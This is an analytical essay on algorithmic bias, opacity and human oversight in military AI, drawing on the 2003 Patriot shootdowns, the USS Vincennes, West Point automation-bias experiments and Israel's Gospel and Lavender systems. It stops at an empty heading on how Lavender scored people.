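# Algorithmic Bias and Human Oversight in Military AI

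## What bias, transparency and oversight mean in defence

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, sort intelligence and advise commanders. Algorithmic bias is a systematic skew in the output of such systems, but in most defence policy debates the term means an unintended and unfair skew for or against a group of people. Two related subjects are transparency, which concerns whether users or outsiders can tell why a system produced a given output, and human oversight, which covers any arrangement by which people supervise, approve, correct or stop a system.

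A single targeting decision can involve bias, transparency and oversight. Suppose an army wants to find members of an armed group who wear no uniform, and its developers build software that treats the use of prepaid phone cards as a sign of membership. Migrant workers in the same district also use prepaid cards heavily, so the software lists some of them as likely fighters. An officer must then decide whether to attack a person on the list, perhaps without knowing that the person was listed for using prepaid cards. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, by Bruun and Bo (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the phone cards as a hypothetical example. It also describes software that classifies groups of armed men as targets in a place where people carry rifles to hunt or celebrate.

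The phone card is a proxy, a measurable sign used in place of something nobody can measure directly. Bruun and Bo expect the most acute errors where fighters wear no uniform, because developers then have little to rely on except assumptions about how an enemy behaves. They also describe the opposite error, in which software fails to detect civilians at all. If the training data (the examples from which a system learns) includes few people in wheelchairs, a tool that estimates how many civilians are near a target may miss them, and the attacker will plan as if they were not there.

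### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

The software in the phone-card example is a decision-support system, which informs a human decision, for instance by proposing targets, but does not itself attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces armed forces' use of such systems back to the 1970s. Early versions relied on elaborate decision trees that engineers wrote by hand, whereas current ones learn patterns from large volumes of data. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once it is activated. Some anti-radar missiles have worked this way for decades.

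An autonomous weapon that misidentifies someone harms them directly, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if somebody acts on its recommendation. People therefore have a chance to catch the decision-support system's error before an attack, and Bruun and Bo want several layers of verification at that stage. The user of an autonomous weapon may have no chance to check anything after activation, so Bruun and Bo want people to exercise their judgment beforehand by confining the weapon to uses such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in places without civilians.

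An indirect harm can still be likely. An officer who approves nearly every recommendation barely protects a misidentified person, and people tend to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call automation bias.

Wood and colleagues find even this division too coarse, arguing that a criticism of one military system often doesn't apply to another. They compare two products for sorting intelligence. Clearview AI, which has offered its facial-recognition system to Ukraine, raises familiar worries about false matches and ethnic bias. Primer's software translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech, so a person's appearance hardly matters, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspect. For weapons that act alone only in the last stretch of an attack, they think the problems are mostly reliability and mistaken targeting. That seems right for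 a missile that looks for tanks or radar stations. But if a weapon that has to recognise people is unreliable, it may well make more mistakes about some people than others, which is again a problem of bias.

### Neutral and value-laden bias

People who argue about bias in military AI often mean different things by the word. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Danks and London (2017), uses it neutrally, for any deviation from a standard. On this account, a weapon tuned to pick out enemy tanks has a useful bias towards tanks. The paper's own military example is a weapon with an added module that stops it from firing at perceived enemy fighters near a protected heritage site. The designers intend the module to make the weapon deviate from what a plain targeting algorithm would do.

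A claim of bias is therefore incomplete without a stated standard. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car that has learned only from the streets of Pittsburgh. It may show no bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but it is plainly biased relative to driving across the United States. Standards can also conflict. A developer who withholds a legally protected trait from an algorithm may satisfy the law but lose statistical accuracy, because the trait carried information.

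The value-laden account reserves the word "bias" for unfairness. A system is biased in this sense if it treats a group of people worse, typically because of gender, age or ethnicity, and the difference reflects inequities in society rather than a technical accident. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, trace the disagreement between the two accounts to motive. People who hold the neutral account mainly want reliable systems that perform well. This is an engineering concern, and engineers can measure and adjust a deviation from a stated standard. People who hold the value-laden account worry about discrimination, and their evidence comes mainly from health care and law enforcement.

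Governments that raise bias mostly mean unfairness. In a 2024 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, nine states including Austria, Germany and Mexico pointed to documented gender and racial bias in AI and warned that systems built on data reproduce existing inequalities. American and British defence policies express similar concerns. States have not agreed on a definition, and delegates have argued over whether bias can be wanted or intended. The neutral sense of the term was available to diplomats early on. UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, acknowledges Danks's input.

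A 2023 report by the experts' group used the phrase "unintended bias". Bode and Bhila, two scholars of military AI, suggest there may be a technical reason for this wording, since every AI system gives some features more weight than others. They object that the phrase plays down the political nature of bias and the harm it does to particular groups, and that unintended bias can still be unlawful and wrong.

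For the policy debate, Blanchard and Bruun propose defining bias as skewed performance that leads a system to behave "unjustifiably" differently depending on characteristics such as race, gender and class. The neutral account counts both a camera that fails in fog and a classifier that fails on one ethnic group as biased. The proposed definition separates them, but most of the difficulty in applying it is judging which differences are justified, which no test result can settle. Danks and London concede that technical means alone often cannot settle such questions.

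### Where bias enters a system

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems*, which classified bias by origin as preexisting, technical or emergent. Bode and Bhila apply those three terms directly to military decision support. Blanchard and Bruun cite the article for a nearly equivalent classification, in which bias comes from society, development or use.

Society shapes the data before any developer handles them. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a data set of terrorist cells that an army has targeted. The data set may be accurate, but if security forces watched some places more closely than others, they found and attacked more cells there, and a system that learns from the record will predict threats in the places that were already under watch. More data of the same sort would not help, because the skew lies in the conduct they record.

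Developers add their own bias through the choices they make in labelling data, designing algorithms and picking measures of success. These choices include the phone card in the opening example and the treatment of age, gender or race as a sign that someone is a combatant. Other biases at this stage come from the mathematics. Bode and Bhila describe class imbalance, in which an algorithm recognises a category less well because the data contains few examples of it. Developers know about this problem and can counter it, for instance with synthetic examples, but only if they make a deliberate effort.

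In use, a system meets conditions that its makers did not foresee. A threat-detection tool that learned from rural scenes may perform badly in a city. Feedback can make errors worse if a system repeatedly flags people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood and nobody corrects it, because its past output then becomes evidence for further flags. Danks and London add a subtler failure, in which the user misreads a correct output. A surveillance system might give each person a score for "surveillance value". The score could measure how uncertain the person's identity is, how likely they are to be doing something suspicious now, or how closely they resemble people in an old database of wrongdoers. An analyst who mistakes one of these meanings for another will watch the wrong people even if the score is calculated correctly.

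Nearly all these military examples are illustrations, and the civilian evidence is firmer. The Global Observatory, a publication of the International Peace Institute, cites a review of 133 biased AI systems from 1988 to 2021, of which 44.2 percent showed gender bias and 25.7 percent showed both gender and racial bias. The reviewers counted only systems with a known bias, so these percentages don't measure how common bias is in AI systems generally. Research on military systems is thinner. Blanchard and Bruun, who drew on published work and expert interviews, call the humanitarian consequences of bias in military AI relatively underexplored.

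### The rules of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, gives these errors their legal weight. Three of its rules matter most for targeting:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and may direct attacks only at lawful targets.
- **Proportionality.** A commander must call off or postpone an attack if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
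- **Precautions.** Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one.

The phone-card error concerns the rule of distinction, and also the rule of precautions if nobody did what was feasible to check the list. The wheelchair error concerns proportionality, because a commander cannot weigh harm to people whom the estimate leaves out. None of the three rules is about equal treatment as such. A separate rule against "adverse distinction" forbids discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar traits, but Bruun and Bo note that lawyers have not settled whether it applies to the choice of targets.

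### Why systems are opaque

To verify a target, a person has to see what the system's output is based on. Complexity is one obstacle. A neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, reaches its output through so many small calculations that even its developers may be unable to say what determined it. Danks and London conclude that if bias can lie in how a system reaches its decisions as well as in the results, it is doubtful whether a person can monitor an inscrutable system for bias at all.

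Military secrecy also limits transparency. Armed forces classify the design of their systems, and Wood and colleagues had to extrapolate how some of the systems they discuss probably use AI. Bode and Bhila find no transparency about military data sets or the assumptions inside them. That matters because, as Danks and London point out, someone who sees only the finished model may never learn that its training data were skewed.

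Commercial secrecy also limits transparency. Private companies build much of this software, treat it as their property and publish mainly advertising. Palantir has delivered two of its Titan vehicles, trucks that carry targeting software, to the US Army, but Wood and colleagues found little public information about what the software does. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace advertises an anti-tank missile whose algorithm learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues calculate that the frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and ask whether that is enough. The comparison is loose, because a developer would choose varied still images rather than consecutive frames, but outsiders who know only the number of frames cannot make a better one.

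Both kinds of secrecy mainly hide a system's workings from people without access to it, although a company can also hide them from the army that buys the system. Complexity makes the system hard for everyone to understand, including the officer using it.

### Approving an attack and stopping one

Military writers describe oversight by the human's place in a "loop" of decision and action. Meslin, ten Thij and colleagues give the usual definitions in *The Use of AI and Robotics in Armed Conflicts*. With a human in the loop, the machine selects a target by criteria that people have set, and a person must press a button before it attacks. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can abort. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after launch. A weapon that cannot attack until someone presses the button falls outside the common definition of an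 autonomous weapon, though authors often discuss it under that name.

The arrangements differ most in what happens if the human does nothing. If each attack needs approval, the system does not attack while the officer is distracted or unsure. If the officer can only intervene, the system attacks after a set time unless the officer stops it. So if the system mistakes a migrant worker for a target, an officer's hesitation would save him under the first arrangement but lead to his death under the second.

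A person's approval of an attack may mean little if they lack the time or information to judge it. For example, an officer given twenty seconds, a name and a score can formally refuse but has no grounds for doing so. This concern underlies the demand for "meaningful human control", a proposed standard under which people must have enough understanding, time and authority to decide on an attack and be accountable for it.

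### Who writes about this, and on what

Moral philosophers tend to ask whether anyone may leave a decision to kill to a machine, and who is responsible afterwards. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues for a ban on weapons with no human in or on the loop, but holds that some on-the-loop weapons may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions. Law and policy researchers, including those at SIPRI, ask whether an army can use a given system under existing rules and what rules states should add. Researchers in human factors, a branch of applied psychology, study how operators use these systems in practice.

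Critical and feminist scholars start by asking who is already considered a threat before anyone writes code. Fisher (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Warfare, and Bias*, draws on Sarah Shoker's argument that under Presidents Bush and Obama the United States had a lower threshold for killing men with drones than for killing women. A threat-assessment algorithm could inherit such assumptions. Fisher also observed that the literature on military AI was largely separate from the evidence of bias in civilian AI.

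A count by Pekarev (2021), in *Working Towards Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, supports her. He reviewed 41 journal articles from 2015 to 2020 and recorded which of 22 concerns each one mentioned. Humanitarian law was the most common, appearing in 33 articles. Bias was not among the 22, and the closest concern, fairness, appeared in three articles. A civilian review, *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, coded 58 sources in a similar way. Of the four themes compared below, human control or oversight ranked first in the weapons articles and last in the medical sources, while bias and fairness ranked last in the weapons articles and second in the medical sources.

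| Theme | Autonomous weapons (41 articles) | Medical AI agents (58 sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Human control or oversight | 25 (61%) | 4 (7%) |
| Accountability | 23 (56%) | 22 (38%) |
| Transparency, explainability | 6 each (15%) | 15 (26%) |
| Bias, fairness | 3 (7%) | 19 (33%) |

The two reviews defined their categories differently, so only the large gaps between their figures mean much. Pekarev counted a theme after a single mention, which makes the low figure for fairness more striking. His search covered only autonomous weapons, so it left out most work on decision support. It also ended before the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Meslin and colleagues found that after those wars began, technical writing turned from hypothetical weapons to ones already in use.

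Developers of military software may see little of this debate. *Data Science in Military Decision-Making* (2024) classified 158 articles by whether they focused on risks or opportunities. It found that 59 percent of those in social-science journals focused on risks, compared with 8 percent in mathematics and computing journals. The review infers that warnings from ethicists and political scientists seldom appear where developers publish. Its other inference, that policymakers get too gloomy a picture, has less direct support because the review did not examine what policymakers read.

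Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, argue that the debate on military AI has focused on the moment of use and neglected the human decisions that come before it. Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2026), in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, find that work on defence data overlooks how armed forces should collect and curate battlefield data. Yet even the moment of use has had little empirical study. Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025), in *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, screened 642 publications for research on how operators in the field decide to deploy an autonomous weapon, and found none that examined it directly. Claims about how these operators would treat a machine's judgment therefore have to rest on evidence from other tasks.

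## Over-trust in machine advice: the Patriot shootdowns and an experiment at West Point

Air-defence crews have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s, and their accidents provide some of the best evidence of how soldiers treat machine advice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire from the ground at missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly jets and killed the three men aboard. Each time, the computer reported an incoming missile that did not exist, and the crew supervising it did not catch the mistake.

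The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is correct. Some authors see it in the US Navy's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. An army that tells its crews to trust the computer less may prevent accidents from over-trust but cause others in which crews reject correct advice.

### How Patriot's automatic mode became normal

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how crews came to rely on the automatic mode. He writes that engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system meant to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot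 works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and ambiguous. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" there, meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual situations.

When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. According to Hawley, the army came out of the war trusting automatic mode more than was warranted, and then cut its crews' training and experience. He had described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and after the 2003 shootdowns an army investigator told him he had predicted everything that happened.

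### The Tornado

A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003 when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

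The computer had classified the Tornado by its flight profile and its failure to answer. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending towards this airfield happened to meet them. The inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known Iraqi threat. The software was biased towards calling an object a missile, in the neutral sense of "bias" that Danks and London use.

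Several safeguards failed at once. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic.

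Training made the crew less likely to hesitate. The army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. An army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) traced the problem to twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, which had weakened some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft. The RAF inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

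American and British investigators stressed different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF transponder and found no negligence. The RAF inquiry listed the transponder fault as only one of eight contributory factors, alongside the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The British list is more useful for thinking about oversight, because a better transponder would have saved this aircraft but would not have prepared the crew for the next false alarm.

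### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The order was supposed to give officers a chance to check the system's judgment before any launch.

It failed on 2 April. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. To prepare for a possible launch, the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries under his command were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so this amounted to an order to fire. He either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor switches on its own radar as it nears its target, and since there was no ballistic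 missile to find, it homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 passing through the area, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

In Central Command's slightly different version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. In both versions, people in three places accepted the same error. Extra approvers probably add little protection if they all depend on similar radars and software.

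An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unjust and a plain case of hindsight bias, since the crews in both incidents had done what the army trained them to do.

### A reliable system with unreliable alarms

Patriot did well at its main task, missile defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reported that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

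The Patriot crews made only eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly jets, so about 18 percent were against their own side. A crew deciding whether to fire needs this figure, because it shows how often the alarm is wrong once it has sounded. Measured against all 41,000 sorties, the two wrongful shootdowns come to about one in 20,000, which sounds very safe and explains how crews could trust the system too much. The board judged that a largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to this war. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

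The Air Force, which has authority over Patriot units, withdrew their permission to fire, even in self-defence. Over the longer term, Hawley writes, the Army accepted that the system is not always right, added oversight of engagement decisions, and taught trainees how to query the system's classifications. As of 2017, however, the Army had not lengthened the training substantially and still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when an exercise departed from its script.

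### Control in name only

Patriot crews could formally have held their fire, but Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that this kind of control has become meaningless in some situations. They say operators cannot deliberate properly because air-defence systems are too fast and operators' tasks are too complex. They add that human control covers less than it used to, because designers have automated one function after another and operators have moved from active control to passive supervision. They drew on a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems and on detailed studies of four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft.

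They propose three conditions for meaningful control at the moment of attack: operators must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decision instead of over-trusting it. The Patriot incidents illustrate failures to meet these conditions. The tactical director did not realise, or did not remember, what "ready" would do. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not see the wider airspace, and the army had trained them to trust the system's classification, which they had a minute to question.

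Bode and Watts also argue that armed forces have quietly come to accept this reduced role as appropriate, and that this undermines talks on autonomous weapons in which states demand a larger one. They want their three conditions written into international law as hard limits.

Bode and Watts, however, picked their four detailed cases because something had gone badly wrong. Such cases can show how control fails, but estimating how often it fails would also require a count of the false alarms that operators caught. The Tornado case is also less hopeless than the phrase "meaningless control" suggests. The Patriot crew had enough time to save the aircraft by waiting, but their training taught them not to. Better training might have made their control meaningful, although Bode and Watts insist that training alone would not solve the problem.

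Hawley agrees with much of their diagnosis. In his view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, whatever the rules require. He also doubts that even well-trained people can watch a screen through long uneventful periods and then intervene correctly. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre after the war, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." In a related problem, civilian pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls lose some of their skill at flying by hand.

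Hawley still supports automatic operation against a mass missile attack, because operators who had to approve every shot would be overwhelmed. This is the hardest case for Bode and Watts, since a law requiring that people be able to scrutinise each targeting decision might forbid the only defence that works against such an attack. The objection is much weaker when an army chooses its own pace, as it generally does when drawing up lists of people to attack, a practice examined below in the case of Gaza.

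### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as the classic example of harm from algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. They cite *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

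The Pentagon's inquiry does not support such a simple explanation. Bode and Watts report that the inquiry found Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that task to human judgment. Aegis did correctly show the airliner's movement. *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the plane was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending towards the ship at fighter speed.

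The system's design probably contributed to the altitude error. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet landing on a carrier. The captain, Will Rogers, did not know about the change. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have found the American jet, which was descending.

The transponder signals also misled the crew. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that Aegis picked up the airliner's civilian signal soon after take-off, but an operator mistakenly thought the airliner was also sending a military signal, which came from a plane on the ground at the same airport. The officer coordinating air defence accepted the mistake because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds of signal. The officer had a sailor check the timetable of civilian flights, but the sailor found no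 match, partly because the control room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight had left late.

Rogers had four minutes to decide whether to fire after the airliner appeared on radar, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, whose captain had held his fire. The navy had since given commanders more freedom to shoot. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data and decided the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane.

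The crew mostly believed that the computer was showing them something else, which looks little like distrust of it. Bode and Watts think that the interaction between the crew and a complex system explains the disaster better than the "under-trust" some analysts describe, and the change of track number supports them. The case is still a useful warning against treating over-trust as the only danger, because a senior officer who checked the altitude on the display would have seen a climbing aircraft.

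Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described early leaks from the inquiry that blamed the sailors. Bode and Watts object that the label "human error" spares the technology from scrutiny, a pattern that others call the moral crumple zone. The navy did, however, support seven years of research into the accident, which led to changes in the Aegis displays.

### Testing the public on a similar task

An experiment can show how often people follow bad advice, which accident reports cannot do because investigators seldom study the occasions when nothing went wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a simplified version of the air-defence problem to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, France and Japan. The samples represented all adults except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults.

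Participants used features such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave a first answer and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation. The experimenters varied at random whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

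Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who know nothing about AI may be wary of it, those who know a little may be overconfident, and those who know a lot should understand its limits. As expected, the predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice rose from 20 percent among people with the least AI background to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. The measure of background combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

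The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than the paper's title suggests. Switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and the main analysis pools good and bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn partly address this in a separate analysis. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of consequential switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. The drop to 16 percent at the top of the scale also rests on few people, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI fully correctly.

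### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

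The West Point experiment measured automation bias by how often participants changed their answer to match wrong AI advice. The measure covered only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to the wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 percent, and civilians in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 percent.

The same paper also gives rates of 8.3 percent and 18.2 percent, about twice as high. The difference lies in what the percentages are percentages of. The lower rates include trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. Since the experimenters randomised whether the advice was correct, about half of the trials should have contained wrong advice, and dividing by that half roughly doubles the rates:

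| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to match wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice, if half | 258 | 796 |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Estimate from the paper's statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The small remaining gap comes from the model's adjustments for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The higher pair of figures is more useful because it shows how often people go along with a machine when it is wrong.

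Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. They conclude that aversion was far more common than over-reliance, and that whatever protected the cadets from over-reliance did not protect them from aversion. The figure is hard to accept as a measure of aversion, because for the cadets it represents 229 trials, almost nine in ten of the roughly 258 in which the advice was correct. More likely, the count includes everyone who kept their first answer, even those who already agreed with the AI and so rejected nothing. The totals support this explanation, because 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of them would produce about 519 trials, almost exactly the number in the analysis.

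### Whether training explains the difference

The cadets' resistance to wrong advice looks real. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons about AI may explain it, though they say they cannot prove this. Their experiment did not assign participants to training, and the two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were mostly men at one American institution, while the civilians were mostly women and came from nine countries.

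Skill and effort may explain part of the gap. In practice rounds, with no time limit and a clear view of the aircraft, cadets chose correctly 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. Many of the civilians may not have understood the task or may not have been trying, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice.

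Cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The results also count against the idea that lessons about AI made the difference, because people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the model separated cadets from civilians. Something about the cadets seems to have protected them, possibly general military training, selection for the academy or taking the exercise seriously.

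The surveys were also three years apart, which makes them harder to compare. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by 2025 many people had seen an AI make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. This is a fair defence of the task but a weaker defence of comparing cadets with civilians, because attitudes to AI are part of what the experiment tests. More civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, but the reverse was true among cadets. The surveys cannot show whether West Point or the intervening years produced the cadets' scepticism.

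Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues see as another sign of good judgment. That response would often be sensible in real life, but in this experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to an assurance they could not check. Patriot crews had also received assurances about their system.

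### From cadets to operators

Even if training does explain the cadets' results, the percentages may not apply to a crew in combat. Cadets are not serving officers, and they finished the survey in about 12 minutes with nobody's life at stake. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, whereas a fielded system may give good advice for months. That difference probably matters a great deal, because a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in a medical informatics journal, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A more reliable system can therefore leave its users less prepared for when it fails.

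The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. It could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine has raised no alarm. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on. Omissions are particularly dangerous with weapons that attack unless someone intervenes. The army board faulted the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for failing to abort a missile. Participants in the experiment could not make a comparable error, because they had to make a decision every round.

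Surveys of military attitudes fill only part of the gap. In 2024, Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed US military cadets about future war, and Lushenko followed in 2025 with a survey experiment on trust in AI in the US military. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, respondents trust AI in theory and have a "conservative understanding" of its appropriate use and oversight. This is encouraging, but people who favour careful oversight in a questionnaire may still follow a wrong recommendation when they have only seconds to decide.

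Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other services and officers later in their careers. They also propose laboratory tests with teams, to study what happens when staff have standing instructions to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, as the army had trained the Patriot crews of 2003 to do.

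## Lavender in Gaza: group traits as signs of a target

Armed forces inferred who was a fighter from sex, age, location and behaviour well before they used AI to do it. In 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in The New York Times that the Obama administration, when counting civilian deaths from drone strikes, in effect treated every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death. The law does not treat a man as a combatant because of his sex or age, but the political scientist Sarah Shoker argues in *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2021) that officials used maleness as shorthand for "combatant" when they assessed the collateral damage of an attack.

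Similar reasoning helped to choose targets. In "signature strikes", the CIA attacked people whose names it did not know because their behaviour matched a pattern that analysts associated with militants. Some officials doubted the patterns, and Becker and Shane report their example of men loading fertiliser onto a truck, who might be bomb makers or farmers. If a strike killed farmers, they would probably be counted as militants because they were men of military age, and nobody would learn that the pattern was wrong.

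### What the Gospel and Lavender produced

Israel used machine learning for the same task in its war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Two of its decision-support systems, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender, became widely known.

Most of the public account of Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham based on accounts from six anonymous intelligence officers who served in the war. They said that Lavender marks people, while another system, the Gospel, marks buildings. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, based on documents and accounts from more than a dozen people, describes the Gospel more broadly, as a system that combines estimates from hundreds of algorithms and proposes coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm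 searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said that the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

Israel has advertised the Gospel's speed. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day. In a blog post of 2 November 2023, described in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military said it was using the Gospel to produce targets rapidly. By that date, the Gospel had helped the army bomb 12,000 targets, according to an army press release cited by the Post.

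### How Lavender scored people

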